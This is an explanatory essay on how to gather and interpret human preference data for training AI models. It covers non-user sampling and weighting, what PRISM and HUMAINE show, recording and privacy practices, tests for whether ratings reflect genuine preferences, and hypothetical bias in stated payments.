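Usage logs leave out people who have never used the product. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues, 2025) cites a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT. That share has probably fallen since, but people who have still never used it may want different things from those who use it.

Zhou and colleagues surveyed 136 people who rarely or never used AI chat models and 94 who used them at least a few times a week. The first group was more than four times as likely to put physical tasks among their three most important, and 60% more likely to include caring for others. The researchers also interviewed 23 people who rarely or never used chat models, many of whom were not opposed to AI and wanted to learn, but found new technology hard to pick up. Long answers can be an obstacle for people who speak English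 as a second language. If current users vote for long answers, an assistant trained on their votes may become even harder for these people to use.

Online panels include few non-users. Zhou and colleagues report that only 5% of online crowdworkers in the US had never used a chat model. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes a sample of 897 users of generative AI and 63 non-users from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies.

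Researchers can partly correct such an imbalance by weighting. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people whether they favour a new rule about AI, and her sample contains more users than the population does (the numbers are invented):

| | Share of sample | Share of population | In favour | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 70% | 40% | 60% | 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.57 |
| Non-users | 30% | 60% | 30% | 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 |

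In the sample, support is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51%. With the population's shares of users and non-users, it is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 30% = 42%, no longer a majority. To get this result from individual answers, the researcher weights each user's answer by 0.4 / 0.7 ≈ 0.57 and each non-user's by 0.6 / 0.3 = 2.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the result depends heavily on 300 people. A common measure of the loss is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it gives 700, so the estimate from 1,000 weighted answers is about as precise as one from 700 answers in a sample that needed no weights. If non-users made up 5% of the sample and 66% of the population, each would count as 13 people, and the estimate from 1,000 answers would be only as precise as one from about 110.

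Weighting also relies on the non-users in the sample thinking like those outside it. Someone who earns money from online surveys but has never tried a chatbot may be an unusual non-user. If only 10% of non-users outside the sample favour the rule, true support is about 30%, and the weighted estimate of 42% is still too high. A researcher can't detect this error from her own data. She also can't weight a group that is missing from the sample, or correct for a characteristic she didn't record.

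Not every project needs non-users. *From Information to Delegation* (2026) compares its sample, 6,304 people in the US and India who shared their ChatGPT and Gemini histories, with each country's adult population. But it argues that active users are the more appropriate benchmark, which is reasonable for a study of how people use these products. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) likewise recruited only active users, 1,252 of them in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and obtained 202,590 conversations from countries that most datasets barely cover. But a developer can't learn from either sample what the public would accept or why some people don't use these products.

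### PRISM's sample

PRISM shows how hard it is to sample many countries through one platform. Kirk and colleagues recruited all participants from Prolific and required fluent English. Prolific could match samples to the census only in the UK and the US, and only for samples of at least 300 people. For the rest of the world, the researchers set up separate studies in 31 countries or groups of countries so that those with the most Prolific workers wouldn't dominate. They set quotas meant to represent each region similarly.

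PRISM could fill its quotas only with workers on Prolific. Every eligible worker in Africa lived in South Africa, and 91 of the 118 participants born in Africa were born there. Of the 50 born in the Middle East, 47 were born in Israel. Many national samples had fewer than 20 people. An analyst can use PRISM to compare Britons with Americans, but a result for "Africa" or "the Middle East" mostly describes English speakers in one country.

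Even the census-matched samples were not fully representative. Prolific matched age, gender and ethnicity separately rather than in combination, and it gave slow-to-fill places to other groups. Kirk and colleagues tried to correct this by selecting participants who fit the census more closely. This left 243 people in the UK and 230 in the US, and some groups were still off by about 7 percentage points. An exact match was impossible in a sample of 300, because the number of Black women aged 18 to 24 would have to be 0.83. Kirk and colleagues also point out that a smaller sample may be less representative in ways the census match doesn't cover, such as income or political views.

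### How the choice of raters changes the result

Kirk and colleagues ran a simulation to test how much it matters who rates the models. They let a small group of PRISM participants pick one model for everybody, the one with the group's highest average rating. Some groups had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn at random from a census-matched sample. Others had 100 people who were all men, all white or all aged 45 and over. The researchers drew many such groups and measured how well the chosen models suited the whole population, as well as women and non-binary people, non-white people and people under 45. They used two measures, a model's average rating and how often people chose it when it was an option.

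Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that people liked less. In the US, groups of men also picked worse models for the population than mixed groups of the same size did. White groups' choices suited the population as a whole slightly better than mixed groups' choices did, but suited non-white people worse. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the white groups.

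The populations in this simulation were samples of a few hundred people, so a group of 100 could include many of the people it was choosing for. This probably made large mixed groups look somewhat better than they would be at choosing for a whole country.

No group could have chosen a model that pleased everybody. US participants chose their most popular model at most 45% of the time when it appeared with up to three others. Some of their other choices may reflect one poor answer rather than a lasting preference for another model, but choosing a single winner still leaves many people with a model they like less.

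PRISM is too small to show reliably which groups disagree. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among the 60 participants born in Asia than it did overall, but Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from even 100 people were noisy. The HUMAINE project, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), used a much larger sample. The researchers work for Prolific and recruited 23,404 people in the UK and the US through it, with quotas for 22 groups defined by country together with age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant wrote messages that went to two unnamed models at once, then said which was better overall and on four specific qualities, or called it a tie. The researchers compared 28 models this way and weighted the results to match census data.

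Model rankings varied more by age than by politics or ethnicity. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth. Chance probably doesn't explain why the shifts by age were about twice as large. It could move many of the lower-ranked models several places, because they were too close to separate, but it should have affected the political and ethnic rankings too.

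Petrova and colleagues assumed that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics add up, so that being over 55 changes a Labour voter's preferences as much as a Conservative's. They checked this using how often people declared a tie. Age and politics combined almost additively in the US, but in the UK the effect of politics depended more on ethnicity. Some of that may be noise, because the smallest combination had only 26 observations. They also didn't set quotas for education or gender, so the results could hide differences between those groups.

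### What to record with each answer

Researchers can compute such group results only if someone recorded who cast each vote. HUMAINE stores each vote with the models shown, the winner and the rater's age, country, ethnicity and politics, so *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) could analyse disagreements between ethnic groups in data that others had collected. The table lists what a project should record and what an analyst can't conclude without it.

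| Record | Without it, an analyst can't conclude that |
|---|---|
| The options shown, their order and any that failed to load | The person preferred her choice to a particular alternative |
| The exact wording and language | Two groups answered the same question |
| What the person could gain or lose | Two sources differ because of tastes, not effort or stakes |
| Time and device | A preference changed, rather than the season or the screen |
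| What she had seen or answered before | An earlier question or answer didn't influence her |
| The purpose of the task | The same preference applies to other tasks |
| On whose behalf she chose | The preference is her own |
| The model's version and settings | People would like the model now in use |
| Her profile | The sample resembles a population, or weights can make it do so |
| A stable pseudonymous identifier | A thousand answers came from a thousand people, or her choices match her statements |
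| Whether she could abstain | She had a preference at all |

Participants may judge more than the text of an answer. HUMAINE displayed answers as the models produced them, so participants could see which model was faster. An analyst who doesn't know the speeds may mistake a dislike of waiting for a dislike of the answer. PRISM showed participants only finished answers and dropped a model from the comparison if it took over 30 seconds.

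Recording the exact wording of a question matters most when a project uses several languages. The German word "sicher" can mean "safe" or "certain". If a researcher asks Germans whether an AI's answers should be "sicher" and records the topic only as "safety", a later analyst may think Germans worry more about danger when they only want the AI to be sure of its facts.

A model's name doesn't fully describe it either. Kirk and colleagues told the models in PRISM to answer in 50 words or fewer. The answers averaged 89 words, which is over the limit but still too short to show much about whether people would enjoy a 600-word answer. Participants also had to use a laptop or desktop computer. They might have preferred shorter answers on a phone, where a long answer fills several screens.

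The purpose of a conversation can change which model people prefer. In PRISM, a small model called Zephyr ranked high when participants discussed controversial subjects but not when they could talk about anything, and Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. A developer who collected controversial conversations one year and ordinary ones the next, without recording the type, could wrongly conclude that people had come to like Zephyr less. A teacher who picks the simpler of two explanations may be choosing for a pupil, and an assistant that treats this as her own preference will oversimplify its answers to her.

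With an identifier for each voter, an analyst can avoid treating one person's repeated votes as independent evidence. Suppose 100 people each vote ten times, and each person votes the same way every time. The 1,000 votes have a margin of error of about 10 points, the same as a survey of 100 people, but an analyst who thinks they came from 1,000 people will report a margin of about 3 points. An identifier also lets researchers check a person's consistency by showing them the same pair twice.

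If people can't abstain, an analyst can't tell a weak preference from no preference. HUMAINE participants declared a tie in 10% of overall judgements but 65% of judgements about trust, ethics and safety. Perhaps the models were equally safe, or perhaps the conversations gave people no way to tell. Suppose 65 of 100 people see no difference in safety, 25 prefer model A and 10 prefer model B. If everyone had to choose and the 65 guessed, A would win by about 58 to 42. That would look like a mild preference across the whole group, although most people had none and the rest favoured A by more than two to one.

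Respondents' profiles also need to be recorded and categorized carefully. Kirk and colleagues let PRISM participants describe their ethnicity in their own words, which produced 264 different descriptions. A language model sorted these into categories but made mistakes, such as labelling people who had written "american" as white. Two researchers checked the labels by hand and discussed their disagreements. Because the dataset keeps the original descriptions, other researchers can sort them differently.

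Facts that apply to a whole dataset belong in a data statement, which records who produced the data, why and under what circumstances. PRISM's data statement describes the participants and their pay of £9 an hour, and notes that 99% of the texts are in English. It also notes that the study's timing affected the topics, since some conversations were about Christmas or the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Finally, it reports two cyberattacks that interrupted participants, some of whom returned hours or days later. Without this note, an analyst might mistake the long gaps in their conversations for a lack of interest.

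### Two records that can be joined

PRISM keeps the survey and the conversations in separate files, and an identifier for each participant connects them. A project can make later comparisons easier by using the same fields for statements and choices. Here are two invented records for the woman who asks for short answers:

| Field | Survey answer | Logged choice |
|---|---|---|
| Record | S-0912 | C-3145 |
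| Person | P-4817 | P-4817 |
| Type | Statement | Choice |
| Local time | 14 September 2026, 19:40 | 21 September 2026, 08:15 |
| Device | Phone | Laptop |
| Language | English | English |
| Question shown | "For everyday questions, which would you rather get from an AI assistant?" | "Which answer do you prefer?" |
| Her prompt | Not applicable | "How do I appeal a parking fine?" |
| Options, in order | 1. Short answers; 2. Long answers | 1. Answer A, 90 words; 2. Answer B, 310 words (full texts stored) |
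| Order of options | Random | Random |
| Options that failed to load | None | None |
| Could she abstain? | Yes, "no preference" or skip | Yes, "about the same" or skip |
| Response | Option 1 | Option 2 |
| Time taken | 6 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Incentive | £2 for the session, whatever she answered | No payment; the conversation continued from her choice |
| Purpose | General preference | Personal errand |
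| On whose behalf | Her own | Her own |
| Model, version and settings | Not applicable | Model M, version 4.2, instruction set 12 (stored); both answers appeared complete |
| Earlier exposure | First session; no comparisons | Record S-0912; 14 earlier comparisons |
| Recruitment | Online panel, quota for women aged 35–44 | Same |
| Profile | P-4817, version of 14 September 2026 | Same |
| Consent to link | Yes | Yes |
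| Consent to public release | Totals only | Totals only |

An analyst who joins these records will see that the woman asked for short answers and picked a long one a week later. The records also show that her survey answer was about everyday questions, while her choice was about a legal procedure, so the two may not conflict. If she picked the longer answer in all 15 of her comparisons, including those about simple facts, the analyst has better evidence that her stated and revealed preferences differ.

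"Not applicable" is more useful than an empty cell, which could also mean that the software failed to save the value. The profile has a date because people move, change jobs and start using AI more. An analyst who matched an old choice to a newer profile might attribute the choice to circumstances that arose after it.

### Detail and privacy

The identifier that links a person's statements to their choices also links everything else they wrote. PRISM participants discussed abortion, religion, disputes at work and intimate relationships. Kirk and colleagues collected no contact details and stored each person's data under an identifier, but someone who recognised a participant from her profile could read all her conversations.

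A few ordinary details are often enough to single someone out. PRISM's six age bands, three genders, eight levels of education and 38 countries of residence make 5,472 combinations for 1,500 people, so many participants are probably the only person with their combination. Four of the countries have only one participant each.

Removing names from the text helps only partly. Kirk and colleagues used software that looks for phone numbers and email addresses, then checked the 167 participant-written texts it flagged by hand and found no personal information in them. But such software can miss a story about a quarrel at a small company that any colleague would recognise. PRISM's terms forbid attempts to identify participants, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that some risk remains.

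Researchers can limit the data they receive. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a script on each participant's computer removed names, email addresses and other personal details from her ChatGPT history before she uploaded it. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their right under European data protection law to obtain their histories and share them with researchers. They had to share their conversations but could leave out other files, such as their ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The researchers told them about the risks and surveyed them afterwards.

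A project should let people answer its survey without agreeing to have their answers linked to months of conversations. It should then compare their answers with those of people who do agree. If the two groups differ, the linked data don't represent everyone who answered. PRISM's consent form gave participants 14 days to withdraw their data, and the researchers promised to remove data after that on request. They need a participant's identifier to find what to delete, but they can't delete copies others have already downloaded.

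Publishing only totals is the most cautious option, but it doesn't protect people completely. If a project reports that 12 of 20 people in a group favour something, and then 11 of 19 after one withdraws, anyone who knows who left can tell that this person was in favour. Projects can reduce this risk by withholding results for small groups and not updating totals after each withdrawal.

Outsiders also can't check the work if a project publishes only totals. They can't correct for the order of the options, try different weights or test whether people who said one thing chose another. A reasonable compromise is to publish totals and a description of every field, and let approved researchers analyse the linked records on a secure system without downloading them. A project can also release regions instead of countries and months instead of exact times, as long as it keeps the precise values for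 its own analysis.

### Demographics as a stand-in for values

Age, gender and ethnicity are among the details that make people easiest to identify, so a project should have a good reason to collect them. One reason is to compare the sample with a census, which researchers can do only on details the census also records. Another is that differences between groups can show whose preferences a project has neglected, as HUMAINE's results by age do.

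Groups that behave alike also tend to hold similar views. *ALPHA* (Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared the audiences of about 1.5 million advertisements on Facebook and Meta's other services with answers to Pew surveys. Similarity between regions in the advertising data had a correlation of 0.87 with their similarity in the surveys. For groups defined by age and gender, the correlation was 0.65. *ALPHA* corrected the advertising data for the size of each group, but advertisers also choose whom to target, so some of the apparent behaviour may reflect what advertisers already believed about these groups.

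A high correlation between groups is little help in predicting what individuals prefer. Suppose half of a population is young and half is old, and that 60% of the young and 45% of the old prefer answer A to answer B. Someone who guesses A for everybody will be right 52.5% of the time. If she knows each person's age and guesses B for the old, she will be right 57.5% of the time. The 15-point difference between groups is large enough to matter for policy, but knowing it raises her accuracy by only five points.

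Studies of individuals support the same conclusion. Kirk and colleagues found that identity had some influence on what PRISM participants talked about. Older people, for example, were more likely to bring up elections and travel. But only 11% of the relationships they tested were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Abdel Haq and colleagues found that telling GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender and family situation didn't meaningfully improve its predictions of their choices. Zhang and colleagues found people with each combination of values in every country they surveyed. An assistant that inferred users' values from their nationality would often be wrong, and could insult them.

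Asking people about their values is more direct. PRISM participants briefly described what mattered to them in life, and many mentioned honesty, hard work or empathy. These descriptions can distinguish people whom a demographic category groups together, but they are harder to compare and may reveal who wrote them. They also can't replace demographic fields for weighting, because no census counts how many people value honesty or prefer short answers.

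## Checking whether an answer reflects a preference

Suppose 1,000 people say in a survey whether they want short or long answers from an AI, and then choose between real ones. Length matters to 700 of them, and they choose what they asked for. The other 300 have never thought about it and tick a box at random. About half of them will later choose the other length, so the matched data will show about 150 people who say one thing and choose another, even though none of the 1,000 has conflicting preferences. To count real conflicts, a researcher first has to find out how many of the survey answers reflect a preference.

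Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that AI developers usually don't check whether an answer reflects a preference. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an assistant on a reward model's scores. The paper distinguishes four kinds of answer and illustrates them with cases from PRISM in which one person scored the same AI response more than once.

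### Four kinds of answer

An answer is a non-attitude if the person who gives it has no opinion on the question. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers were only weakly related on several issues. One PRISM participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" on three occasions, and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. People without an opinion may answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and adding a "don't know" option can change a survey's results dramatically. Neutral options also affect results for language models. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models and found that the values a model stated generally matched its forced choices better when it could give neutral replies about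 its values. When the models could also stay neutral in the choices, the match fell to around zero or below for many of them.

A person constructs a preference when she forms it while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. A PRISM participant asked whether Kanye West is a good role model, and the AI declined to take a side. The participant scored this reply 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct preferences this way and have no complete ranking in their heads to report.

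Some of the evidence for this view comes from preference reversals, which Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein described in 1971. People may choose one of two options but favour the other when they put a number on each. In the best-known case, one bet offers a good chance of a small prize and the other a small chance of a large one. Many people choose the first bet but set a higher price on the second, probably because naming a price draws their attention to the size of the prize. In a project that compares ratings of AI answers with choices between them, the ratings and choices could disagree for the same reason, even if nothing is at stake in either task.

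A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the measurement, such as a confusing scale or a text the person didn't read. In one PRISM conversation, the AI repeated the prompt word for word. The participant scored this 1 on one occasion, which makes sense, and 47 on another.

Finally, a genuine preference reflects what the person values, even if she hasn't decided how strongly she feels. One participant wrote that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, and gave the AI's agreement scores of 63 and 85. Ghafouri and colleagues classed this as a genuine but unsettled preference about whether an AI should agree with political statements. Firmer preferences change little over time or with different wording, and they predict what people do.

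Ghafouri and colleagues would treat each kind of answer differently. They would train on genuine preferences, drop non-attitudes or give them less weight, interpret constructed preferences cautiously and improve the questions that produced them, and fix the fault that caused an artifact.

Scores alone often can't show whether an answer reflects a preference. PRISM participants scored up to four answers side by side, so the same plain greeting might score higher next to three dull ones than next to a warmer one. Four of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, which may only mean that someone left the slider in the middle. Researchers have to build tests into the study from the start to separate these explanations.

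### Four tests

Most of the details in this table come from Ghafouri and colleagues, who estimate costs as a share of the annotation budget.

| Test | Procedure | What a failure suggests | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Show each person 5–8% of her items again, at least 20 items later and preferably in another session | She has no opinion or answers carelessly | 5–10% |
| Rewording | Write a second version of 10–15% of the items with the same meaning | She constructs her answer from the wording | 15–25%, including repetition |
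| Reversed order | Show the same two answers in opposite positions | She favours a position or settles for the first acceptable answer | None for group averages if the order is random; one more judgment per pair to test individuals |
| Comparison of groups | Check whether people in different groups who agree on related questions also agree on this one, and interview some of them | The groups understand the question differently | 50% or more, as part of a full validation study |

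Repeating items is the easiest check to add. If five people each judge 2,000 items at $0.50 per judgment, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person. Even 20 give only a rough estimate, since someone who agrees with herself 70% of the time will typically score between 60% and 80%. Most volunteers and crowdworkers judge far fewer than 2,000 items, so with a large and varied sample, researchers can measure how reliable a question is, but rarely how reliable a particular person is.

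*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives an idea of how often people repeat a preference. Participants compared AI answers that drew on their personal details with answers that didn't, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better", and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". A change from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as inconsistent, as did a switch to the other answer.

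Because of this result, the researchers kept only the 291 clear preferences out of 673 for their model. But the repeat test included only 46 strong and 29 slight preferences, so chance could easily produce a difference of 15 points. Keeping only clear preferences also excluded the choices people found difficult, so the reported accuracy of 72.8% doesn't apply to those.

Rewording a question takes more skill. "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" mean roughly the same thing, but adding "and complete" to a question about accuracy changes its meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues treat "harmful" and "dangerous" as equivalent, which is doubtful, since an insult can be harmful without being dangerous. They suggest that an expert could write 1,000 such pairs in two to four hours, but that allows at most about 14 seconds per pair. If different people see the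 two versions, the test needs no extra judgments, but it shows only whether wording changes the average answer. To find out whose answers depend on the wording, the researcher has to show both versions to the same people.

A researcher can show people the same two answers again with their positions swapped. Someone with a firm preference will pick the same answer every time, someone who picks at random will do so about half the time, and someone who always picks the answer on the left never will. Picking the same answer well under half the time therefore points to a habit of choosing by position. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a similar test, in which raters judged again how similar two answers were, after a delay and in reversed order. No rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. These raters were judging similarity, though, and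 people may be less steady about what they like.

All three of these tests miss differences in what people mean by a word. One person calls an answer helpful when it is informative, another when it is emotionally supportive, and a third when it gives her something to do. Each can apply her own meaning consistently for years. A question about helpfulness then lacks measurement invariance, the property of measuring the same thing in every group that answers it.

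Suppose two groups rate an answer about divorce, and both score it around 90 for accuracy and 20 for warmth. If the first group scores it 85 for helpfulness and the second scores it 30, the groups may understand "helpful" differently, or the second may want more warmth. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 people about how they understood the question. An easier precaution is to ask about accuracy and warmth separately and avoid the word "helpful".

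Asking people to explain their choices is not a reliable test either. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between AI answers and then justify each choice on a new page. For four of each person's choices, the new page presented the rejected answer as the one they had picked. Participants reported only 9% of these 200 swaps. One participant picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but after the swap praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it confused Lucifer with a planet.

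A fluent explanation is weak evidence that someone had a preference when they chose. But the result doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary, because people couldn't see the two answers side by side again and may have trusted the page. Some gave reasons that fitted their real choice, and 40% showed some awareness of the swaps during or after the task.

### Inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms

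Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets that weren't designed for these tests. In PRISM, they searched for cases where the same person had scored two nearly identical combinations of prompt and answer. They report 683 such pairs, and in 136 of them (19.9%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. Only 44 of the 136 involved exactly the same prompt, answer and model. They classified these 44 by judging their content and scores, and found 25 non-attitudes (57%), 14 constructed preferences (32%), four artifacts (9%) and one unsettled genuine preference (2%). Since they classified only inconsistent cases, these percentages don't show how often people answer without an opinion.

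All 25 non-attitudes concerned routine exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, or factual questions. This is partly a result of the method, because the researchers judged that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. They found no non-attitudes among the 18 cases that involved opinions, values or tasks such as writing a story. The paper is mainly about contested values, but this analysis gives no evidence that people lack opinions about them.

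The paper also claims that the typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar pairs they rated. This is probably a mistake. A robustness check in the appendix, which uses the same similarity threshold, includes 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% conflict. Each of PRISM's 8,011 conversations began with up to four answers to one prompt, giving up to 48,066 pairs of different answers. If the check included those pairs, most of the "conflicts" are cases where a participant scored a good answer above a bad one.

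In the second dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of similar prompts. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases (35.7%). For three pairs of prompts judged equivalent, people's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing. In four other pairs, one prompt was meant to be worse, but people rated the milder one more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of cases. The results for these seven pairs depend on one researcher's judgment of how the prompts compare.

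Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure to find out whether inconsistency affects the overall results. They had language models sort the prompts into themes such as child harm and privacy. For each person and theme, they divided the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance expected in a random selection of that person's ratings. A ratio near 0 means that the person rated everything in the theme alike. A ratio near 1 means that the ratings varied as much within the theme as overall, which they take as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

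People with lower ratios, who were more consistent, rated prompts as more harmful. The more consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and the correlation between a person's ratio and average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are more permissive, so averaging over more of them won't cancel out their influence.

They also simulated a developer having five people rate each prompt and labeling it harmful when most of the ratings were above 50. According to the abstract, filtering out inconsistent raters flips this label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points. The effects appear smaller in the appendix. Using only the more consistent half of the raters flipped 17 of the 150 labels, or 11%, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. These add up to 28, or 18.7%, which is probably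 the source of the published figure. The 13-point figure is the gap between the two halves' average ratings (13.2 points), and dropping one half shifts the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Using a random half of the raters would also have flipped some borderline labels, so part of the 11% may be unrelated to consistency.

The measure itself is a bigger problem. Li and colleagues chose prompts ranging from benign to clearly harmful. Suppose one rater gives 90 to every prompt about child harm and 20 to every prompt about privacy, however mild or severe. Her ratio is 0, so she looks perfectly consistent. A second rater gives 20 to the mild prompts and 90 to the severe ones in both themes. Her ratio is about 1, so she looks inconsistent, although she noticed the differences that the dataset was built to contain. She will also look more permissive about child harm, because she rates the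 mild prompts low. At least part of the link between inconsistency and permissiveness could come from raters like her.

### Whom a filter would remove

A developer who dropped the less consistent half of these raters would get a stricter model and might believe she had only removed noise. Li and colleagues, who collected the data, treat disagreement about harm as information about people's values.

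There is little sign that the filter would remove particular demographic groups. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, ethnicity, politics and other traits barely predicted a person's ratio, though with 97 raters they couldn't rule out small effects. The risk is greater in a project with several languages. If a poor translation confuses everyone in one country, their answers will be inconsistent, and the filter will remove all of them even though the researcher should have fixed the question instead.

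Filtering can also remove people who think hard or change their minds. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, people decided which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session included the same six cases twice. On average, people changed their answers to a repeated case 6–20% of the time, and they did so more often on hard cases. Those who took longer to decide were also somewhat less consistent, which doesn't fit the idea that inconsistency is mostly carelessness.

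Some participants came to rely more on whatever mattered most to them, such as the years of life a patient would gain. They may have been tired and taken a shortcut, or worked out what they believed. The researchers note that we can't tell which from the choices alone. An AI that learns from the later answers could therefore copy a shortcut, but one that ignores them could miss people's considered views.

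*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) similarly suggests that people's answers can change because they have learned. Its participants labelled techniques of social influence in texts, then relabelled some of the texts after more practice. Agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, though perfect agreement would have meant that nobody had learned anything. Experts were more consistent than others.

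In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) go further and argue that it is normal for preferences to change. People have short-term wants and lasting commitments, both develop through experience, and asking about a preference can itself alter it. On this view, a constructed preference isn't necessarily defective. A person who first thinks about an AI's political neutrality while answering a survey may form an opinion that she keeps.

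Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this. They say that if someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat that as a weak preference and train on it. They also describe filtering as the conservative option, which may discard real preferences, and suggest giving doubtful answers less weight instead. Their main argument against relying solely on a better noise model is that different faults need different remedies. A noise model can't recover an opinion that doesn't exist, and it won't detect that a rater is responding to wording.

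They argue that inattention alone doesn't explain why raters are inconsistent, because inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with the content. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering or weighting by consistency produces a better reward model.

A reward model's accuracy can't settle whether the answers it was trained on reflect preferences. When Wu randomly swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 10% of a training set's comparisons, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The gap between the scores of better and worse answers halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Random errors therefore shrink the gap, as a lower scale parameter would, and a developer who checks only accuracy may miss them.

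A researcher can often use repeated questions without removing anybody. Suppose she asks the 1,000 people about length again a week later. The 700 with a preference repeat their answer, while about half of the 300 who guess, or 150 people, change theirs. She should also expect about 150 people's statements to conflict with their choices by chance. Since she found 150 conflicts, she has no evidence that anyone's stated and revealed preferences differ. If she had found 250, about 100 would need another explanation. This assumes that guessers pick both options equally often and that nobody's taste changed during the week. She can check the second assumption by asking some people twice in the same session, when tastes have little time to change.

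## When hypothetical answers differ from real decisions

Someone who answers a survey question the same way every time may still act differently when the choice has real consequences. Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would do or pay and what they actually do or pay. Researchers often express it as the ratio of stated to actual payments. If people say they would pay $30 for something and a similar group actually pays $20, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio below 1 means people understated what they would pay.

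The economist Peter Bohm compared hypothetical and actual payments as early as 1972. The subject drew wider attention after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. According to *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018), lawyers struggled to put a value on protecting Alaska's wildlife and coast. A clean coastline has no market price, so economists had to ask people what it was worth to them.

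### Errors in level and errors in ranking

People can get every amount wrong in a survey and still put the options in the right order. Suppose they say they would pay $30 a year for a faster AI assistant and $15 for one that remembers past conversations, but actually pay $20 and $10. A developer who builds the faster version first has made the right choice, although she will earn less than she expected. Suppose they also say they would pay $24 for better privacy but actually pay $8. Privacy comes second in the survey and last in their spending, so a developer who followed the survey would build it too early.

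An error in level can also add the same amount to everything. If people say they would pay $30 for one assistant and $25 for another, then pay $20 and $15, both stated amounts are $10 too high but the $5 difference is right. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, reviewed 57 studies that compared hypothetical choices with more realistic ones. In one, people overstated how likely they were to buy a steak, and so the total they would pay, but not how much extra they would pay for particular features. A study of salmon had a similar result. Many of the other studies also found errors in totals but not in trade-offs, once the analysts had allowed for differences in the scale parameter.

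Other studies found errors that can change the ranking. In a food experiment, information about health risks affected people's choices more when the choices were hypothetical, while information about taste affected them more when people had to buy and eat the food. A company that relied on the hypothetical answers might remove an additive and lose customers who dislike the new flavour.

When someone compares two AI answers without putting a price on either, an error that affects both equally cancels out. Prices are harder to interpret. The returning PRISM participants bid $0.43 more for a week of the personally adapted model than for the ordinary one, but they didn't have to pay. If they overstated both bids by the same amount, the $0.43 difference is correct. If they overstated both by 50%, the real difference is about $0.29.

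### How large the bias is

The main syntheses of studies comparing stated and actual payments are *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001), *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005), and *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018). *Contingent Valuation and Revealed Preference Methodologies* (Carson, Flores and colleagues, 1996) instead compared survey answers with values that economists had inferred from behaviour, and got a very different result.

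| Synthesis | Evidence | Survey answers compared with | Ratio of stated to actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 experimental studies | Actual payments | Average about 3 |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 studies, 83 comparisons | Actual payments | Median 1.35, average 2.60, range 0.76 to 25.08 |
| Penn and Hu | 131 studies | Payments in realistic experiments | Average about 2 |
| Haghani and colleagues | 57 studies of choice experiments | More realistic choices | No single ratio, because the studies measured different things |
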